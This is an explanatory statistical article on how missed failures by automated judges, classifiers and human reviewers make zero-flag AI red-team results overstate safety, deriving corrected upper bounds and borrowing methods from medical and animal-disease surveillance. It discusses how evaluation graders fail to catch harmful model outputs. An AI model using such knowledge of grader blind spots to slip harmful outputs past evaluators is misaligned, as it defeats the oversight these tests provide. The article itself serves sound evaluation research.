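# Missed failures in AI safety testing: how grader and classifier errors bias observed failure counts

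## What a count of flagged failures measures

Before a company releases an AI model, its own staff or outside testers send the model a large set of prompts, many of them meant to provoke dangerous or abusive answers, and count the harmful outputs. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), testers usually score each response for harmfulness, compare the total with that of earlier models or with a threshold, and publish the result in safety reports and system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Because reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow and expensive, many testers use an automated judge, which may be a second language model with written grading instructions or a smaller classifier trained on labelled examples.

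Suppose a test produces 10,000 outputs and the judge marks none of them as harmful. This does not establish that the model gave no harmful answers, because the judge may have mistaken a harmful answer for a harmless one, and the record would look the same. Surgeons who report a series of operations without complications face the same problem, as do lawyers who search a large archive for the few relevant documents. Much of the statistics for this problem comes from those two fields.

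### Four possible results for one output

An output is a failure if it is harmful by a stated reference standard, such as careful expert review. The grader, which may be a language-model judge, a trained classifier or a human reviewer, flags the outputs it classifies as failures. Each output is therefore either a failure or harmless, and either flagged or unflagged. The following table shows how 10,000 outputs might be divided among these four groups in an invented test.

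| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

The true failure rate (p) is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The grader's errors have several measures, which differ in what they divide by:

- Sensitivity (s), also called recall, is the share of failures that the grader flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of failures that the grader does not flag, 1 − s: 40 of 200, or 20%.
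- The false-flag rate (f) is the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags: 49 of 9,800, or 0.5%. Specificity is 1 − f.
- The elusion rate is the share of unflagged outputs that are in fact failures: 40 of 9,791, or 0.41%.

The number of flags to expect follows directly. A share p of the outputs are failures, and the grader flags a share s of those, which contributes s·p. The remaining 1 − p are harmless, and the grader flags a share f of those, which contributes f·(1 − p). So

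expected flag rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0209, or 209 flags in 10,000 outputs. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same relation, f + (s − f)·p, to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which a language-model judge flags. They also point out that a judge with s = f is useless for this, since its flag rate is the same whatever the true failure rate.

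The 209 flags are close to the 200 real failures only because 49 false flags roughly offset 40 misses. That balance shifts with the true failure rate. If the same grader marked a test with 5 failures in 10,000 outputs, it would raise about 54 flags, nearly all of them false. With 2,000 failures, it would raise about 1,640, which is too few. This grader's count would match the true count at a failure rate of about 2.4%, so judging whether a grader overcounts or undercounts requires some idea of how common failures are.

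A grader with a false-flag rate of 0.5% would raise about 50 false flags in 10,000 harmless outputs, and the chance of it raising none is negligible. A count of zero therefore shows that the grader almost never flags harmless outputs of that kind, so the only error left to consider is a missed failure. This is also true when people re-read every flagged output and discard the false flags, so that the published zero means "none confirmed". Re-reading removes false flags, but it cannot recover a failure that the grader left unflagged.

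### The bound under a perfect grader

If the grader makes no errors (s = 1, f = 0), the number of flags is the number of failures, and how to interpret a count of zero is an old problem in medical statistics. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) answers it for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular serious complication in their own patients.

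Let each output be a failure with probability p, independently of the others. One output is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the probability of a clean record has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

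For n = 10,000 the result is 0.030%, or three failures in 10,000 outputs. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This shortcut is the "rule of three", which Eypasch and colleagues take from a 1983 paper by Hanley. They recommend it for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact 14%.

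The 0.030% is a worst case, and the true rate may well be far lower or even zero. If the true rate were above 0.030%, fewer than 5 in 100 tests of this size would record no failures. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They wrote that it was premature or even irresponsible to call such a technique the method of choice on the basis of a single study.

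The same formula gives the test size needed to support a claim. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns the reliability of reinforcement-learning policies, about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate under 5% at 90% confidence. In the running example, increasing the confidence level to 99% raises the bound from 0.030% to 0.046%.

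### What the 0.030% takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent draws from a stated test distribution and that the grader flags every failure. The claim applies only to that distribution.

Outputs are often not independent when testers sample a model many times on the same prompt. If the 10,000 outputs are 20 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the answers to any one prompt always turn out alike, the test contains only 500 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 0.6% instead of 0.03%. Real answers to the same prompt usually vary somewhat, so the correct bound is between these two figures.

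The bound covers only outputs drawn in the same way as those tested. Kaur lists it as a separate condition of any safety evaluation that the test inputs represent those the model will meet in use, and adding more prompts does not make up for inputs that don't. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, testing and deployment can differ widely even when nobody disputes the test record. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages, where testers start the agent at each stage ten times and it fails every time. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before this record no longer shows, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at or below 1 in 100. The answer is up to 169 attempts, by their analytic bound, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning,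 and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both answers assume that success rates measured from the testers' prepared starting points are at least as high as those in deployment, and the test gives no evidence on that.

Medical reviewers have long recognized the need to check whether a study detected every event. The framework *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* has them ask, of any study that reports zero events, how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients it covered, and for how long. AI evaluation has been slower to ask about detection. Feng and colleagues write that current practice mostly treats the verdicts of language-model judges as ground truth. Using human graders would not guarantee detection either. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, a study of 30 reviewers who rated medical cases, the estimated sensitivity of individual reviewers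 ranged from 5.6% to 93.1%, with a mean of 65%. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical model of how the reviewers' ratings agreed, but it is hard to attribute such a wide spread to those assumptions alone.

Kaur defines the harm rate in her formulas as the rate "under the scoring rule in use", so a stricter judge produces a higher rate. Her theorems therefore hold for any judge, but a clean result with a lenient judge bounds only the rate of harms that judge would flag. A reader of a safety report usually wants the rate by the reference standard, and the bound applies to that rate only if the judge detects every harm. Otherwise, zero flags bound s·p instead of p, and the upper bound on p rises above 0.030% by an amount that depends on the sensitivity s.

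Of the three premises, complete detection matters most for the rest of the subject. The first question is how to state a grader's miss rate without understating it.

### Misses divided by the wrong total

To learn how often a grader misses failures, testers compare its verdicts with reference labels on a sample of outputs. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for audio-language models, which accept spoken as well as written input, and uses a language-model judge to decide whether each harmful request succeeded. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without knowing the model, the defence condition or the judge's verdict. The responses came from five models, with and without the defence, and included some from deliberate attacks.

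| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: unsafe | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Human label: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

A judge can miss a failure only in an unsafe response, so the false negative rate should be calculated over unsafe responses. Lin and colleagues instead divide by all 500 responses and report a rate of "only 3/500", or 0.6%. Of those responses, 186 were unsafe, so the miss rate is 3/186, or 1.6%, and the sensitivity is 98.4%.

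The correction changes little here, since 1.6% is still a low miss rate for the sample. The error from dividing by all outputs grows as failures become rarer. If only 20 of the 500 responses had been unsafe and the judge had missed the same three, 3/500 would still be 0.6%, but the miss rate would be 15%. If only three had been unsafe and the judge had missed them all, the figure would still be 0.6%. Dividing by all outputs estimates (1 − s)·p, which is small whenever failures are rare, as they are in safety tests of well-behaved models, even if the grader is poor.

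The other error in this table, flagging safe responses, is much larger. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses (13.7%), so it counted 226 unsafe responses where the annotators found 186. In all 43, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested a lawful alternative, and the judge reacted to the topic. Lin and colleagues conclude that the bias is "strictly one-sided" and that their published attack success rates are upper bounds on the true ones. The three misses mean that the bias is not strictly one-sided, but the conclusion about the totals holds up reasonably well. If these two error rates hold for every model and attack in the study, the judge overcounts whenever fewer than about 89% of responses are unsafe. However, this overcount does not make a test with zero flags more reassuring. A judge like this one would flag well over a thousand of 10,000 harmless responses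 of the same kind, so a test with zero flags must have used a different grader or very different outputs.

Overall agreement hides misses in a similar way. The judge and annotators agreed on 454 of the 500 responses, or 90.8%. *Evaluation* (2020) explains that this kind of accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each class is. When failures are rare, nearly all the weight falls on specificity. In the invented test with 200 failures among 10,000 outputs, a grader that never flagged anything would have zero sensitivity but would still agree with the reference standard 98% of the time.

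### Miss rate and elusion rate

The elusion rate, the share of unflagged outputs that are failures, can be similarly misread because it also counts failures that got past the grader. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are failures and the grader flags 2 of them and nothing else, its miss rate is 80%, but the elusion rate is only 8 in 9,998, or 0.08%. A tester who samples the unflagged outputs and finds hardly any failures may conclude that the grader is good, when the result mostly reflects how few failures there were. The elusion rate can also be high when the grader misses few of the failures. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are failures and the grader flags 855 of them and nothing else, it misses only 5%, but 45 of the 145 unflagged outputs are failures, an elusion rate of 31%.

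The term comes from litigation, where lawyers use software to pick out relevant documents and then check a sample of those it left behind. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for practitioners, warns that reviewing only such a sample can overestimate recall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones, which gives a misleading impression of perfect recall.

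When a test ends with zero flags, the elusion rate and the miss rate are as far apart as they can be. Every output is unflagged, so the elusion rate is the share of failures among all 10,000 outputs. If there were three failures, the elusion rate is 0.03% and the miss rate is 100%. The grader may still be useful, since a grader with a 50% chance of flagging each failure would miss all three one time in eight.

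## The upper bound after zero flags when sensitivity is known

The 0.030% bound for 10,000 unflagged outputs assumes a grader that flags every failure. Suppose instead that the grader's sensitivity, s, is below 1 and known exactly. In practice, testers estimate s from a sample, with some error, but treating it as exact makes it easier to see where the correction comes from.

### Deriving the bound

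Assume for the moment that the grader never flags a harmless output. An output can then go unflagged because it is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, or because it is a failure that the grader misses, which has probability p·(1 − s). The two add up to 1 − s·p. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all n go unflagged is

(1 − s·p)^n.

As with a perfect grader, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

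1 − s·p = 0.05^(1/n), which gives p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s ≈ 3/(n·s).

The numerator is the bound for a perfect grader, so the correction is to divide by s. Here s is the grader's average sensitivity over all the failures that the test distribution produces. The formula holds even if the grader catches some kinds of failure nearly always and others hardly ever, as long as s is the right average for the failures in this test.

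For 10,000 unflagged outputs the bound changes as follows.

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on the true failure rate | Failures per 10,000 at that rate | Unflagged outputs needed to return to 0.030% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030% | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.037% | 3.7 | 12,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.060% | 6 | 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.150% | 15 | 50,000 |

A grader that misses one failure in five raises the bound by a quarter, less than moving to 99% confidence does. Low sensitivities raise it much more. The human reviewers of medical cases had estimated sensitivities from 5.6% to 93.1%. If they graded these outputs equally well, the bound would be 0.53% for the least sensitive reviewer and 0.032% for the most sensitive.

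The last column is n/s. Since n and s enter the approximate bound only as a product, 10,000 outputs under a grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 give the same bound as 5,000 under a perfect one. Low sensitivity can therefore cancel the advantage of a larger test. Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57% for 520 prompts without a harmful response and 0.14% for 2,100. If the judge in the larger test caught only a quarter of the harmful responses, its bound would also be 0.57%.

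The upper bound is uninformative when it reaches 100%. For 10,000 outputs, this happens at a sensitivity of 0.030%, because such a grader would flag nothing 5% of the time even if every output were a failure. The threshold is higher for smaller tests. With 20 outputs, any grader with a sensitivity below about 14% gives no useful bound.

If a grader flags none of n outputs, testers can claim that the failure rate is below a threshold T only if the grader's sensitivity is at least about 3/(n·T). At lower sensitivities, the upper bound is above T. With 10,000 unflagged outputs, claiming a rate below 0.1% requires a sensitivity of about 30%, and claiming a rate below 0.05% requires about 60%. A reader who does not know the sensitivity can still judge whether the grader plausibly reaches the required level.

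### Why false flags can be ignored

A real grader also flags some harmless outputs. With a false-flag rate f, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − s·p − f·(1 − p))^n.

At any failure rate below 100%, false flags lower the chance of seeing zero flags, so that chance falls to 5% at a lower failure rate. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and one false flag per 10,000 harmless outputs, the upper bound would be 0.025% instead of 0.037%. Setting the false-flag rate f to zero gives the highest bound, so it is the conservative choice.

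The lower figure is also hard to justify because testers usually measure the false-flag rate, f, on other outputs, and it may be lower on the ones in this test. If they assumed f was 0.03%, the bound would be zero, and a higher f would make it negative, even though the absence of flags suggests that f is lower than that on these outputs.

Reviewers who re-read the flagged outputs bring f close to zero, but they can also dismiss real failures. For livestock disease testing, *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health agency (APHIS), sets specificity at 100% because laboratories should confirm positive results during an outbreak. It notes that this confirmation step lowers the sensitivity of the whole procedure. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, multiplies the sensitivities of successive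 steps. If a grader catches 80% of failures and reviewers confirm 90% of the failures it passes to them, the combined sensitivity is 72% and the bound is 0.042%. If the grader flags nothing, the reviewers have nothing to dismiss, so the grader's 80% sensitivity applies.

### Why the count cannot reveal the sensitivity

For a given number of tested outputs, the chance of seeing zero flags depends on the grader's sensitivity s and the failure rate p only through their product. Consider two models, each tested on 10,000 outputs. The first fails in 0.02% of outputs, and its grader catches every failure. The second fails in 2%, and its grader catches one failure in a hundred. In both tests s·p is 0.02%, so the testers should expect two flags and have a 14% chance of seeing none, even though the first model produces about 2 failures and the second about 200.

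Statisticians call p non-identifiable in such a case because different values of p give exactly the same distribution of data. A larger test does not help. With a million outputs, both tests would produce about 200 flags, so the testers could estimate s·p quite precisely but still could not tell which model they had.

More unflagged outputs lower the bound for any assumed sensitivity, but they don't reduce the relative uncertainty that comes from not knowing the sensitivity. After a million unflagged outputs, the bound is 0.0003% for a perfect grader and still a hundred times higher, 0.03%, for one that catches one failure in a hundred. To separate s from p, testers need evidence from outside the count, such as a set of failures with reference labels, a careful re-reading of some unflagged outputs, or an independent second reviewer.

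The same limit applies to Kaur's results, which concern the rate under a given scoring rule. She says that raising detection sensitivity is the only way to make a very rare kind of harm detectable in a test of feasible size. Her reporting template has over twenty fields, including the sample size, the correlation between outputs and the confidence bound, but none for the share of harms that the scoring rule misses. The closest field records how often the whole procedure finds harm in a reference model known to be capable of it. That rate is lowered both by harms the judge misses and by prompts that fail to elicit harm, so it doesn't give the judge's sensitivity alone.

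### How animal-health surveys handle the same problem

Veterinary authorities face this problem when they have to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease, typically to export live animals or to regain disease-free status after an outbreak (Stevenson, 2021, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*). They check a sample of animals with a test that misses some infections. The infected animals correspond to failures, the diagnostic test to the grader, and the prevalence of the disease to the true failure rate.

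The survey begins with a "design prevalence", a level of infection that it should be able to detect. It tests the hypothesis that the disease is present at that level or higher. If enough animals test negative, the authorities reject this hypothesis and conclude that the prevalence is lower. Stevenson and Sergeant point out in *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR* that this is weaker than showing that the disease is absent, which would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

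For a large population and a test without false positives, Sergeant gives the design prevalence that n negative results can rule out as

(1 − exp(log(1 − SeP)/n))/SeU,

where SeP is the required confidence and SeU the sensitivity of the test. With SeP at 0.95, exp(log(0.05)/n) is 0.05^(1/n), so this is the corrected bound for unflagged outputs in a different notation. The formula also gives the sample size. Stevenson and Sergeant plan a survey for brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in dairy herds. They use a milk test with 90% sensitivity and want 95% confidence of detecting the disease if at least 5% of herds have it. They need 66 herds. A perfect test would need 59.

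Sergeant also shows why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the population is clean. That probability depends on how likely infection was before the survey. If the authorities thought the disease was equally likely to be absent or present at the design prevalence, a negative survey with 95% sensitivity raises the probability that the population is clean from 50% to 95%. If they had put the chance of infection at 90%, the same survey raises it from 10% to only 69%. Likewise, 95% confidence in an upper bound on a model's failure rate is not a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

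### Small populations and false positives

The simple formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample and that every positive result is correct. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, wrote that most surveys until then had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions were "virtually always invalid". Their formula drops both. It first gives the probability that a sample of n animals contains j infected ones, and then the probability of each possible number of positive results, true and false, from those animals. For a survey with no positives at all, it reduces to

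the sum over all j of P(j infected in the sample) × (1 − s)^j × (1 − f)^(n − j).

For a sample to produce zero flags, the test must miss every infected animal and give no false positive on any healthy one. In a very large population with f = 0, the sum simplifies to (1 − s·p)^n, as before.

When false positives are likely, a survey that allows no positives would fail many healthy herds. The method therefore sets a cut-point, the largest number of positives at which the herd still passes. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* reworks one of Cameron and Baldock's examples, a survey for foot-and-mouth disease in a herd of 265 animals. The disease, if present, is expected to infect at least 30% of the herd, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%. If the survey tests 14 animals and passes the herd when at most one is positive,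 an infected herd has less than a 5% chance of passing and a healthy one about a 97% chance. A survey that allowed no positives would need only eight or nine animals but would fail a healthy herd about one time in six.

False positives become a bigger problem as the disease becomes rarer. In Stevenson and Sergeant's brucellosis example, which has 5,000 herds, lowering the test's specificity from 100% to 98% raises the required sample from 66 herds to 221, and they treat eight or more positives as evidence of disease. *FreeCalc*, an online calculator from the animal-health company AusVet, does this kind of calculation. AusVet also has a simpler calculator for tests without false positives, in which a single positive counts as infection.

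The cut-point matters to AI testers mainly when they plan a test, because a plan that requires zero raw flags will almost certainly fail if the grader flags 0.5% of harmless outputs. Once a test has ended with no flags, the testers can set f to zero and use the simple formula.

The size of the population matters when the claim concerns a fixed batch of outputs instead of everything the model might produce. Suppose a service logged 10,000 conversations in one day, and a grader read them all and flagged none. There is no sampling error, so the batch can contain failures only if the grader missed every one of them. If there were d failures and a grader with sensitivity s missed each independently, the chance of this is (1 − s)^d. At 95% confidence, the batch contains at most 1 failure if the sensitivity is 0.8, at most 4 if it is 0.5, and at most 13 if it is 0.2. A count of zero means that there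 were no failures only if the sensitivity is 1. These limits are too low if many of the failures are near-copies of one another, since a grader that misses one would probably miss the rest.

### When a classifier defines the harm

Some statistical work on language models defines harm as whatever a classifier labels harmful. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A "safety oracle" labels the answers. It may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and they make no assumptions about how it works. They bound the probability that the oracle labels an answer harmful.

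They sample answers and compute the upper bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for a proportion. When the oracle labels none of the n answers harmful, the bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so the bound is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. In 64 of the 70 settings they report, the oracle labelled no answer harmful, and the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The bounds are this high because each setting had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (words or pieces of words), which by the formula amounts to between about 11 and 95 answers.

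If the oracle misses failures, these figures are upper bounds on s·p, the rate of failures it detects. They don't cover a dangerous instruction that uses no word on the list, for example. If the oracle catches half of the harmful answers to the prompt, the upper bound on p rises from 3.8% to 7.6%, or from 28.4% to 57%. If its sensitivity is 28.4% or less, the 28.4% figure puts no limit on p, because dividing it by the sensitivity gives 100% or more.

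The "sound" in the title refers to the paper's main contribution, a lower bound on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. They search the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. Since the search covers only part of the tree, the total cannot exceed the probability of harm as the oracle defines it. This bound holds with certainty, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bounds hold only at a stated confidence.

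Missed failures can make the upper bound too low, but they leave the lower bound valid because omitting harmful answers only makes the total smaller. False flags can make the lower bound too high. Several of the answers that the paper lists as harmful begin with a warning and then give general information that includes a word on the list, and a careful reviewer might not call all of them failures. The paper's two stated limitations concern the size of the search and the model's internal features. It gives no sensitivity for any of its oracles, so a reader cannot convert its upper bounds into bounds on the true failure rate.

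## The upper bound when sensitivity is itself uncertain

Testers estimate a grader's sensitivity, s, from a calibration set of failures that experts have already labelled. If the grader flags 27 of 30, the simplest estimate of s is 0.9, and dividing the 0.030% bound for 10,000 unflagged outputs by 0.9 gives 0.033%. This treats 0.9 as exact, but 30 failures give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. The calculations below account for that uncertainty, but they assume that the calibration failures are a fair sample of those the test could produce, which is often untrue.

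### Why the point estimate gives too low a bound

A grader with a sensitivity of only 0.735 would flag at least 27 of 30 failures one time in forty. If that is the grader's real sensitivity, the correct bound is 0.041%, and a true failure rate equal to the reported bound of 0.033% would produce a clean record 8.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The sensitivity could also be higher than 0.9, but that matters less because sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot fall below 0.030%. The bound rises without limit as the sensitivity approaches zero.

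The problem is worst when the grader flags every calibration failure. Three out of three, 30 out of 30 and 300 out of 300 all give a sensitivity estimate of 1 and an upper bound of 0.030%. Yet a grader that misses half of all failures has a one-in-eight chance of flagging three out of three, and its correct bound is 0.060%.

More careful methods can have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues lower their limit on the judge's flag rate to allow for errors in the estimated sensitivity and false-flag rate. The allowance for sensitivity is proportional to ŝ(1 − ŝ) divided by the number of calibration failures, where ŝ is the estimated sensitivity. It is therefore zero whenever the judge catches every calibration failure, even if there were only three. The formula also uses a normal approximation, which is poor for very rare events. For a judge with a perfect calibration record, 10,000 unflagged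 outputs would be enough to certify a failure rate below 0.027%, although a model failing at that rate would pass such a test 6.7% of the time. The paper's own comparisons are far from this extreme. In one, with a threshold of 25% and 100 human labels, every practical method has less power than a test that uses the judge's exact error rates.

Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million disease surveys using tests with sensitivities between 60% and 100%, estimated from 50 to 5,000 validation samples. Plug-in intervals, which treat these estimates as exact, contained the true prevalence much less often than the stated 95%. The prevalence ranged from 0 to 100%, so most surveys had many positive results. With many positives, the count is precise, and error in the sensitivity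 estimate accounts for much of the remaining uncertainty. With zero flags, the count itself is the larger source of uncertainty, and the plug-in bound is less far off as long as the calibration set is reasonably large.

### Splitting the 5% error

A simple way to get a valid bound is to divide the permitted 5% error between the two unknowns:

1. Compute a 97.5% upper limit U for s·p, the rate of failures that the grader detects. After zero flags, U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n, which is 0.0369% for 10,000 outputs.
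2. Compute a 97.5% lower limit L for s from the calibration set. This is the lower end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. For 27 of 30 it is 0.735. When the grader flags all m failures, it is 0.025^(1/m), or 0.884 for 30 of 30.
3. Divide U by L.

The upper limit U on s·p and the lower limit L on s are each wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. When both hold, p = (s·p)/s is at most U/L. This upper bound on p is 0.050% if the grader flagged 27 of 30 calibration failures and 0.042% if it flagged all 30.

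The bound now depends on the size of the calibration set. If the grader catches every calibration failure, the bound is 0.126% with three such failures, 0.053% with ten, 0.042% with 30 and 0.037% with 300. Beyond a few hundred, adding more hardly lowers the bound, because U does not depend on the calibration set.

DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) call this approach projection in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* and apply it to a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of about 3,300 people tested positive. The sensitivity estimate came from 122 people who had recovered from the disease, and the false-positive rate from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic. A standard interval based on the normal approximation ran from 0.3% to 2.2%, and the projection interval ran from 0.1% to 2.8%. In simulations with similar values, the standard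 interval contained the true prevalence only about 90% of the time. The projection interval contained it practically every time but was about 46% longer on average.

Much of that excess width comes from guarding against the worst case for every unknown at once. Testers can reduce it by splitting the 5% unequally. If they allow 4.5% for the count and 0.5% for the sensitivity, the bound falls from 0.050% to 0.046% for 27 of 30, and from 0.042% to 0.037% for 30 of 30. They must choose the split before seeing the results. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similarly unequal split. It computes a 99.9% interval for each of the three unknown rates, searches the combinations inside those intervals, and keeps every prevalence that a test at the 4.7% level does not reject.

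### Published intervals at zero positives

Epidemiologists developed most interval methods for surveys with some positive results, and several of them work poorly when there are none. The width of the normal-approximation interval depends on estimated variances, which are all zero if the survey has no positives and the harmless controls have no false positives, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The simplest bootstrap, which simulates new surveys at the observed rates, also returns zero every time.

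Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 interval avoids this collapse by adding a few imaginary observations to each sample before applying a normal approximation. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, it contained the true prevalence about as often as it should. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, compared it with their own "melding" interval. Melding represents the uncertainty about each rate by a probability distribution, draws many values from the distributions, calculates the prevalence from each set of draws, and takes the interval's limits from the resulting prevalences.

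For zero flags, melding draws s·p from Beta(1, n), a distribution over proportions that is concentrated near zero, with a mean of about 1/n. For a grader that caught x of m calibration failures, the upper limit uses draws of s from Beta(x, m − x + 1). The following table applies the formulas to 10,000 unflagged outputs with the false-flag rate set to zero. The upper end of a 95% interval is a 97.5% limit, so it is higher than a 95% upper bound.

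| Method | 27 of 30 caught | 30 of 30 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate of s, 95% upper bound | 0.033% | 0.030% |
| Melding, 95% upper bound | 0.035% | 0.031% |
| Melding, upper end of 95% interval | 0.043% | 0.038% |
| Split error, 95% upper bound | 0.050% | 0.042% |
| Lang–Reiczigel, upper end of 95% interval | 0.054% | 0.048% |

Melding gives a much less conservative upper bound than the split-error bound because it rarely draws a very low sensitivity together with a very high s·p. When the grader caught 27 of 30 known failures, the melded bound is only slightly above the plug-in figure.

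Bayer and colleagues simulated surveys of 100 people, with 60 positive controls, 300 negative controls and a prevalence between 0.5% and 2%. When the test had no false positives, both methods contained the true prevalence more than 95% of the time. At a prevalence of 0.5%, such a survey would have no positive results more than 60% of the time, so these simulations include many clean records. With false positives, the lower limit of the Lang–Reiczigel interval was wrong too often, which does not affect its use as an upper bound. The simulations support melding, but Bayer and colleagues do not prove its coverage.

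Both formulas give strange results at zero flags if testers also include an estimated false-flag rate. If the grader caught 27 of 30 failures and flagged none of 300 harmless controls, the Lang–Reiczigel upper limit rises from 0.054% to 0.37%, because the formula adds one imaginary false flag to the controls, implying a false-flag rate of about 0.3%. Melding is unaffected when no controls are flagged, but a single false flag among 200 controls makes its upper limit exactly zero. The draws for the false-flag rate are then nearly always above the draws for the flag rate in the test, and the method sets the prevalence to zero whenever that happens. Setting the false-flag rate f to zero, as in the simple formula, removes both problems.

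### A Bayesian bound

A common Bayesian prior for both the grader's sensitivity s and the failure rate p is the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). After the grader catches x of m calibration failures, the distribution for s becomes Beta(x + 1, m − x + 1). Flor and colleagues use the same rule for the sensitivity of a diagnostic test. The n = 10,000 unflagged outputs then contribute the likelihood (1 − s·p)^n.

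The clean record also changes the distribution for s. A clean record is plausible over a wider range of failure rates when the grader's sensitivity is low, so the update gives low sensitivities more weight, roughly in proportion to 1/s. For 27 of 30, the distribution shifts from Beta(28, 4) to about Beta(27, 4), the distribution melding uses. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore 0.035%, the same as the melded bound. For 30 of 30, it is 0.031%. The choice of prior matters little with this much calibration data. If testers start with Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1, the bound for 27 of 30 is 0.034%.

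Without a calibration set, the prior determines the result. Assume that every sensitivity between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a fixed failure rate p, the average chance of zero flags is

∫ e^(−n·p·s) ds from 0 to 1 = (1 − e^(−n·p))/(n·p).

At n·p = 3, where a perfect grader would record no failures 5% of the time, this average is 32%. It falls to 5% only at n·p = 20, so the upper bound rises from the rule of three's 3/n to 20/n, or from 0.030% to 0.20% for 10,000 outputs. Graders with sensitivity below 0.15 contribute about 95% of that 5%.

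Other priors give very different answers, depending on how much weight they put near zero.

| Belief about the sensitivity | Mean sensitivity | n·p at which the average chance of zero flags is 5% | Bound for 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.030% |
| Known to be 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.060% |
| Beta(2, 1), more weight on high values | 0.67 | 6.3 | 0.063% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.5 | 20 | 0.20% |
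| Beta(½, ½), more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.3% |

Three of these beliefs have a mean sensitivity of 0.5, yet their bounds differ by a factor of more than twenty. An estimate that a grader "probably catches about half" of failures is therefore not enough to determine a bound. The bound depends more on the probability that the grader catches almost no failures than on its mean sensitivity.

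The rule of twenty averages over s for one failure rate at a time, so it doesn't give the probability that p is below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires a prior for p, which has a large effect when there is no calibration data. With uniform priors on both s and p, the 95% upper bound on p after 10,000 unflagged outputs is 61%, because the prior on p treats very high failure rates as plausible and an almost useless grader could hide them. With a Beta(1, 100) prior on p, which has a mean of about 1%, the upper bound is about 3% before the test and 1% after it. Once the grader has caught 27 of 30 calibration failures, however, switching from the uniform prior on p to this one has about the same effect as adding 100 unflagged outputs to the 10,000.

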